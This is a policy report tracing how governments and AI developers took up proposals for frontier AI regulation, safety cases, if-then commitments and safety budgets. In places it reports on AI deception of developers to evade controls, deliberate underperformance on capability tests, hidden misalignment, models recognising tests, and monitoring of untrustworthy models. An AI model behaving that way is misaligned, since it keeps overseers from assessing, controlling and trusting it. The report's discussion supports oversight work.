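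Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). According to Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing for a vote, citing recent attacks by "rogue AI agent swarms". The House Speaker, Mike Johnson, warned against smothering innovation, and President Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax.

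China probably comes closest to requiring permission. Since August 2023, companies there have had to complete a security assessment and file with the internet regulator before offering certain generative AI services to the public. These rules apply at release and largely concern content, and they don't require a licence to train a model.

### Compute thresholds

Lawmakers have used computation to decide whom to regulate because developers can estimate how much a training run will take, while a model's abilities are hard to measure and impossible to test before it exists. Computation is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication.

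Bengio and colleagues give no FLOP figure for the frontier systems they want regulators to watch. Every number below came from somebody else.

| Measure | Threshold | Main duties | Status in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US executive order, October 2023 | 10²⁶ operations; 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Report training, security and test results to the government; report large computing clusters | Revoked on 20 January 2025 |
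| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Notify the Commission; evaluate the model; reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; secure the model | Duties apply since August 2025 |
| California SB 1047 | 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million in training cost | Safety plan, ability to shut down, outside audits, no release at unreasonable risk of critical harm | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish a safety framework and transparency reports; report incidents | In force since January 2026 |
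| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Similar to SB 53, with a 72-hour limit for reporting incidents | Signed in December 2025; takes effect in January 2027 |

A rule of thumb shows what the numbers mean. Training compute is about 6 × parameters × training tokens, where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. The 6 arises because each token costs about two operations per parameter when the model makes its prediction, and about four more when the training process corrects it. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens therefore needs

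6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, was about this size. It is well above the European threshold but only a little over a third of the American one. EU law would require its developer to evaluate the model and report serious incidents, but SB 53 would not treat it as a frontier model.

The executive order came closest to the paper's proposal for supercomputer monitoring. It required companies to report any cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations a second, and Romney's bill later used the same figure. At full theoretical speed, such a cluster would perform 10²⁶ operations in under twelve days. Real training runs might achieve 40% of that speed and take about a month. The order came out six days after the October version of the paper, too soon for the paper to have shaped it. Trump revoked the order on his first day back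 in office, which ended the reporting requirement. SB 1047 would have made operators of large clusters check who their customers were, but SB 53 dropped that requirement.

### Is computation a good proxy for danger?

The main technical criticism of compute thresholds is that training computation measures how much work went into a model, while the danger depends on what the model can do. Sara Hooker, then head of Cohere's research lab, made this case in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Developers can get more ability from the same amount of training computation by using better algorithms or by letting the finished model think for longer before it answers.

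A fixed compute threshold can quickly become outdated as training methods improve. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that training algorithms become 2.5 times more efficient each year. At that rate, a result that took 10²⁶ FLOP in October 2023 would take about 6.4 × 10²⁴ three years later, which is below even the European threshold. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which came close to OpenAI's best public model in mathematics and programming. Its base model took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, also below that threshold, because only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters are active for any one token.

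Governor Gavin Newsom gave a related reason for vetoing SB 1047. He wrote that focusing on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous.

In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler replied to the technical criticism. They treat training compute as a first filter because it is easy to measure, developers can estimate it before training starts, and a threshold exempts nearly all developers from the paperwork. Regulators then examine the few models above the threshold and base any substantive restrictions on what they find.

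That is a good defence of a threshold that someone can revise. The European Commission can change its figure and can also designate a model that falls below it. The American bills are less flexible. Changing the definition in Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would take another act of Congress. According to Trahan's summary, the FRONTIER Act would let officials raise the threshold by rule, but the summary mentions no power to lower it, even though better algorithms are a reason to do so. Bengio and colleagues wanted requirements to depend on capabilities, and on this point the critics of compute thresholds are closer to the paper than the laws are.

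### Whistleblowers, incidents and liability

Governments have done more to adopt the paper's less prominent requests, such as whistleblower protection and incident reporting, than to adopt licensing. SB 53 protects employees who report catastrophic risks, and EU whistleblower rules cover breaches of the AI Act. The RAISE Act has no such protection of its own. All three laws require incident reports. California gives developers 15 days to report in most cases and 24 hours when lives are in imminent danger. Federal proposals would add further reporting requirements. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) describes a bill that would make developers report dangerous capabilities, and under the FRONTIER Act, reportable incidents would include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls.

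The FRONTIER Act would also stop states from imposing their own transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties for frontier AI. According to a document from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), an earlier draft from the same sponsors would "federalize" SB 53, RAISE and Illinois's SB 315. That draft would raise the budget of the government's AI testing centre from $15 million to $100 million a year. A supporter of the paper may find this an awkward trade, because the federal government would gain emergency powers and a much better funded testing centre, but existing state laws would be lost.

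Governments have made the least progress on liability. SB 53 and RAISE penalize companies for failing to report, but create no new liability for the harm itself. SB 1047 would have let California's attorney general sue over harm caused by a breach of the law. In Europe, the Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw its proposed AI Liability Directive. A separate directive on defective products, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, covers software but does not single out frontier AI. The closest U.S. proposal is the duty of care in the Senate negotiators' draft, which would require developers to design products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* also reports a House Democrat's draft that would make it easier to sue AI developers.

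### What the authors did next

Several of the paper's authors later worked directly on these laws, which is stronger evidence of influence than similarities between the texts.

In August 2024 Bengio, Hinton and Russell, who co-wrote the paper, joined the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig in writing to California's leaders in support of SB 1047. They called the bill the "bare minimum" for effective regulation, and cited in its favour that it had no licensing regime and let companies assess their own risks. "Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress" had recommended that governments be ready to license future systems. That is compatible with supporting the bill, but the letter's argument suggests they expected little support for licensing. Hinton and Bengio also backed the RAISE Act.

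Bengio's largest role has been chairing the International AI Safety Report, the scientific assessment that governments agreed to at Bletchley. Sören Mindermann was scientific lead of its first full edition, published in January 2025. The senior advisers included Hinton, Russell, Andrew Yao, Dawn Song and Ya-Qin Zhang, as well as Arvind Narayanan, one of the sceptics. The report recommends no policies, so it presents the authors' evidence to governments but not their policy requests. Some of that evidence reached California through a June 2025 report by academics whom Newsom had asked for advice after his veto. Their report drew on the international one, and SB 53 built on theirs.

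The connection is more direct in Brussels. Bengio chaired one of the working groups that drafted the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Jan Brauner, another co-author, became the first staff member of the safety unit in the European Commission's AI Office, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. The office evaluates models that pose systemic risks. A consortium led by FAR.AI, which includes the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, helps it with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*. Under the AI Act's timetable, the Commission has been able since August 2026 to fine developers of models that pose systemic risks up to 3% of worldwide turnover, and to require them to restrict or withdraw a model.

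In that post, Brauner could influence how the office applies the law, but not the 10²⁵ threshold, which negotiators had settled before the office existed. In *Is effective altruism's catastrophist risk agenda shaping EU AI enforcement?*, Bertuzzi (2026) reports that many officials in the unit have links to effective altruism, a movement concerned with doing the most good, and that a focus on catastrophe is increasingly influential there. The paper's authors are a small part of the network this evidence describes.

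The office also illustrates the paper's concern that AI regulators would have too little money and talent. Transformer found that in autumn 2025 the office had about 125 staff and no head for its safety unit. Its budget was €46.5 million, less than half the £100 million that Britain's AI Security Institute started with, even though the institute has no law to enforce.

### After the 2026 elections

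Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January. Bills that haven't passed by then lapse, so the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill will have to reintroduce them. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely but would still need Trump's signature.

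Britain, which hosted the first summit, has no frontier AI law. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact", to be pursued through Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. According to the Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Most of these items appear in the paper, but they also appear in nearly every other proposal of the past three years. Business Quarter reported that Burnham indicated these principles should come before a British AI bill (*Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, December 2026).

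Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November, promising outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web reported that the call sets no deadlines or common risk limits (*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*). OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed it, but Google, Meta, the United States and China did not.

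## What became of safety cases, if-then commitments and the one-third safety share?

Most leading AI developers have published if-then commitments, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind now write something close to safety cases. No company or government appears to have adopted the one-third safety share. Companies that took up these ideas mostly kept the decisions for themselves. Bengio and colleagues wanted governments to set the risk threshold a safety case must meet, but developers still largely choose it.

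### How a safety case works

Engineers already write safety cases for aircraft, medical devices and defence software. The writer starts with a main claim, for example that a system is safe enough to release, and breaks it into smaller claims that together imply it. Each smaller claim needs evidence and must be falsifiable, so the writer states what finding would disprove it. Then someone who didn't build the system checks the case for gaps.

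Suppose a developer wants to release a model, and a regulator asks whether the model would let someone with little training break into a power company's computers. The developer might reply that the model isn't good enough at hacking. Researchers call this an inability argument.

| Claim | Evidence | What would refute it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Main claim:** release adds very little to the risk of a serious attack by a novice | Claims 1 to 4 | The failure of any of the four |
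| **1.** The novice would need the model to find a security flaw and write code that exploits it | Past attacks; interviews with security experts | A workable attack that skips one of these steps |
| **2.** The test tasks are no harder than the real ones | Times that professionals take on both | A real target that is easier than the tests |
| **3.** The model can't do the test tasks | 60 attempts, no successes | Repeated successes |
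| **4.** The tests brought out the model's full ability | Testers gave it good tools, trained it further on hacking and looked for deliberate failure | Better results with a new tool, or signs that the model held back |

Sixty failures in 60 attempts are not conclusive evidence that the model cannot succeed. If the model had a 5% chance of success on each attempt, it would still fail all 60 about 4.6% of the time (0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046). By the usual 95% standard, the tests rule out a success rate of 5% or more, but nothing lower. Even a low success rate matters because an attacker can keep trying. At a 5% success rate, 20 independent attempts would produce at least one success about 64% of the time (1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64). The developer therefore needs either many more tests or good evidence that the tests are much easier than a real attack.

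Bengio and colleagues give two reasons for putting this work on the developer. Current tests can easily miss a dangerous ability, so a clean result shouldn't count as proof of safety. Governments may also be unable to build enough expertise quickly, while developers already know their own systems. The government would set the risk thresholds, have experts and outside auditors check the case, run independent tests, and hold the developer liable if its claims turned out to be false. These checks are important because developers have a commercial reason to leave out their systems' weaknesses.

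The authors add that the case is easier to make for a weaker system. Someone who expects AI to stall can accept the rule because they would expect compliance to stay easy. But as models improve, developers can no longer argue that a model is unable to cause harm, and must show either that their safeguards would hold even if the model tried to or that it wouldn't try. *Safety Cases* (2024) sorts the arguments in roughly this way. David Krueger, one of Bengio's co-authors, helped write it two months before the *Science* version.

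### Who writes them

Britain's AI Security Institute did much of the early research on safety cases. In November 2024 its researchers helped to write a template for arguing that a model lacks the ability to carry out dangerous cyberattacks. In 2025 they sketched safety cases for more capable models, including one that relied on monitoring and restricting a model that might be untrustworthy. These were research exercises, and the institute can't require anyone to produce a safety case.

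Google DeepMind has gone further with its Frontier Safety Framework, which defines "critical capability levels" at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without extra precautions. A model that reaches one of these levels can go on general release only after an internal governance body finds its safety case adequate.

Anthropic began with a practice run, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), in which Bowman, Wagner and colleagues argued that the company's deployed models posed a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of autonomous actions that contribute to a catastrophe. METR saw redacted and unredacted drafts and published its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) the same day as the report.

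In Europe, the voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI gives developers a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, and Meta refused. Signatories must give the AI Office, a public authority, a detailed justification of why their models' systemic risks are acceptable, and state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. This requirement comes close to the paper's proposal, though the code doesn't require the full structure of a safety case.

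### What METR found when it checked

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) illustrates how large the exercise becomes for a capable model. The section on misalignment, meaning a model's pursuit of aims its developers did not intend, has eight numbered claims. The third, that severe and pervasive hidden misalignment is very unlikely, has four supporting claims, which draw on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, the training of the current models, and tests of their behaviour. Anthropic also lists limitations, including that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. Claude, the model family being assessed, also reviewed the assessment, and the report includes that review.

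According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company had raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low". In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes examined the new rating in a review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. In a safety case, this is called an inability argument, and it gets weaker with each new model.

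They were much less impressed by the rest. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Jurkovic and colleagues could not determine whether the models were misaligned. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

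An earlier review shows more clearly how a correct conclusion can come with a poor safety case. In May, METR (2026) assessed Anthropic's February argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Anthropic's evidence included a small survey of how its staff used the model, in which it had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of later evidence, including its own tests. It would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone. Under the paper's proposal, a developer in that position has not met its burden of proof, and a regulator could send the case back, whereas METR could only publish its objections.

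By November, METR had much better access, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative from the published report, as they disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. That concern is reasonable, since details of how AI accelerates AI research could help competitors do the same. It also supports review by a public regulator, which could read such evidence in confidence and still have the power to act on it.

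Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks the discussion of auditing safety cases is premature given the state of the science. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra 2026) argues that companies' claims about loss of control are too imprecise to "verify" or "disprove", and that outside investigators should first produce and publish far more evidence. Several of Anthropic's numbered claims, though they look more precise, state only that something is "somewhat unlikely" or "likely to be mitigated", and it is hard to say what finding would refute them.

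### If-then commitments

A safety case supports a decision about a particular model, while an if-then commitment is made earlier and sets out what a company will do if a model turns out to have a certain ability. Anthropic, for instance, committed to stronger protections against theft and misuse for any model that could significantly help people with a basic technical background to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In May 2025 it applied those protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had this ability.

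If-then commitments are older than the paper. METR introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023, five weeks before the paper's October version. At the Seoul summit on 21 May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish similar frameworks. They agreed to define the level of risk they would consider intolerable and, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level.

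Four more companies joined later. By December 2025, twelve had published a framework, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The other eight signatories, including Mistral, Samsung and the Chinese developer Zhipu, had not.

| Element | Frameworks that include it, out of 12 |
| --- | --- |
| Safeguards on deployed models | 12 |
| Some form of internal or external oversight | 12 |
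| A process for updating the policy | 12 |
| Protection of model weights against theft | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| A timetable for evaluations | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests designed to bring out a model's full ability | 7 |

Every company plans to revise its policy, but a third of them don't say when they would stop developing a model. Three frameworks have no capability thresholds, so they lack the condition that would trigger an if-then commitment.

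Some of the promises have since weakened. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause allowing it to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In early 2026 Anthropic replaced its policy with a third version. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode complained that this version abandons the company's unilateral commitment to slow down or stop if it can't give enough assurance about risk. As Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. He also argued that Anthropic can do much more to raise industry standards if it is at the frontier, and listed costly steps it had taken for safety, such as adopting strict biological safeguards and delaying its Mythos model.

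This defence has some merit, since a company that stops alone may simply give the lead to a less careful one. But companies had competitors in 2023 too, and a promise that they abandon under competitive pressure does little to address the paper's concern that competition drives them to cut corners. Bengio and colleagues wanted these commitments only "to bridge the time until regulations are complete", and that period has lasted longer than they hoped.

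Companies do sometimes slow down. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing part of their training after a series of misalignment incidents in 2026. Outsiders have a harder time telling whether a company has kept a specific promise, partly because people can disagree about whether the "if" condition has been met. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed the company's own early warning threshold, which Anthropic had updated since its previous report. The safeguards promised in the "then" can also fail. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes an eleven-month gap in the classifiers the company uses to screen for misuse. The gap led Anthropic to worsen its past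 rating for some chemical and biological risks.

Part of the if-then idea is now law. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework that covers how they define and assess capability thresholds. A developer that ignores its framework breaks the law, but it sets the terms itself and can loosen them if it publishes the new version and explains the change. The EU code calls for signatories to define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached, and to proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable.

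### A third of the budget

The paper called for major tech companies and public funders to spend one-third of their AI R&D budgets on a list of research problems and on "ensuring AI safety and ethical use", but this proposal has no comparable history of adoption. The broad list includes interpretability (the study of how models work inside) and tests for dangerous abilities, as well as methods for reducing bias and tools for defending against cyberattacks and biological threats. For public funders, the paper suggested grants, prizes and advance market commitments, which are promises to buy a product if somebody develops it.

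A company with an AI R&D budget of $9 billion would have to spend $3 billion on all this, half as much as the $6 billion left for everything else. "Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress" nevertheless calls a third "comparable" to what companies spend on AI capabilities. That would be accurate only if about half of the remaining $6 billion went to work that improves neither safety nor capabilities, such as fitting models into existing products.

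"Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress" doesn't explain why the safety share should be one-third. It argues that larger models won't automatically solve safety problems and that few researchers work on them. These points support a large increase in funding, but they would support a quarter or a half just as well. A simple fraction is easy to remember, and press coverage repeated it.

The same fraction appeared a week after the October version in *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023). This notice from Russell's centre at Berkeley contains the statement of the first International Dialogue on AI Safety, a meeting of scientists held near Oxford that month. The statement calls on leading developers to commit at least a third of their AI R&D to safety, and on governments to fund academic and non-profit research on AI safety and governance "in at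 least the same proportion". This is nearly the same demand as the paper's, though it leaves out ethical use. Four of the paper's co-authors, Bengio, Yao, Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang, convened the meeting, and six of the statement's 19 signatories were co-authors, so it isn't independent support.

The statement also called on developers to show "to regulators' satisfaction" that their systems would not cross defined red lines. So within a week of releasing the paper, which didn't include safety cases, some of its authors had publicly supported putting the burden of proof on developers.

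The closest thing to a company commitment came in July 2023, before either text, when OpenAI promised a new team 20% of the computing power it had secured to date. The team would spend four years working out how to control AI systems smarter than people. The words "to date" made the pledge a fixed amount instead of a continuing share. If OpenAI's computing power then tripled, the pledge would come to less than 7% of the new total. In May 2024 the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left and OpenAI disbanded it. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team never received anything close to 20% and that the company had repeatedly turned down its requests.

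No large AI developer appears to publish what it spends on safety. Reuters reported that OpenAI spent $6.7 billion on research and development in the first half of 2025. A third of that would be about $2.2 billion. For comparison, the *State of AI Report 2025*, by the investor Nathan Benaich, put the combined 2025 spending of eleven American AI safety organisations at about $133 million, and Britain's AI Security Institute launched an international fund for alignment research in July 2025 with £15 million. These figures don't measure OpenAI's internal spending on safety, which could be much higher.

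Even a company that wanted to comply would have trouble showing that it had. Much of the training that stops a chatbot from giving dangerous answers also makes it more useful to customers. Suppose the company with the $9 billion budget spends $500 million on dedicated safety teams and $2.5 billion on training of this mixed kind. Its safety share is under 6% if it counts only the first sum, and exactly a third if it counts both. A binding target would give it a strong reason to count both, which would let it comply without spending any more on safety research.

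A safety team may also have many staff but use few chips, or the reverse, so a company could spend a third of its salaries on safety but devote far less than a third of its computing power to it. Anthropic filed for a stock market listing in October 2026, and American accounting rules make listed companies disclose their total R&D spending, but not how much of it goes to safety. The European, Californian and New York laws don't require companies to disclose safety spending either.
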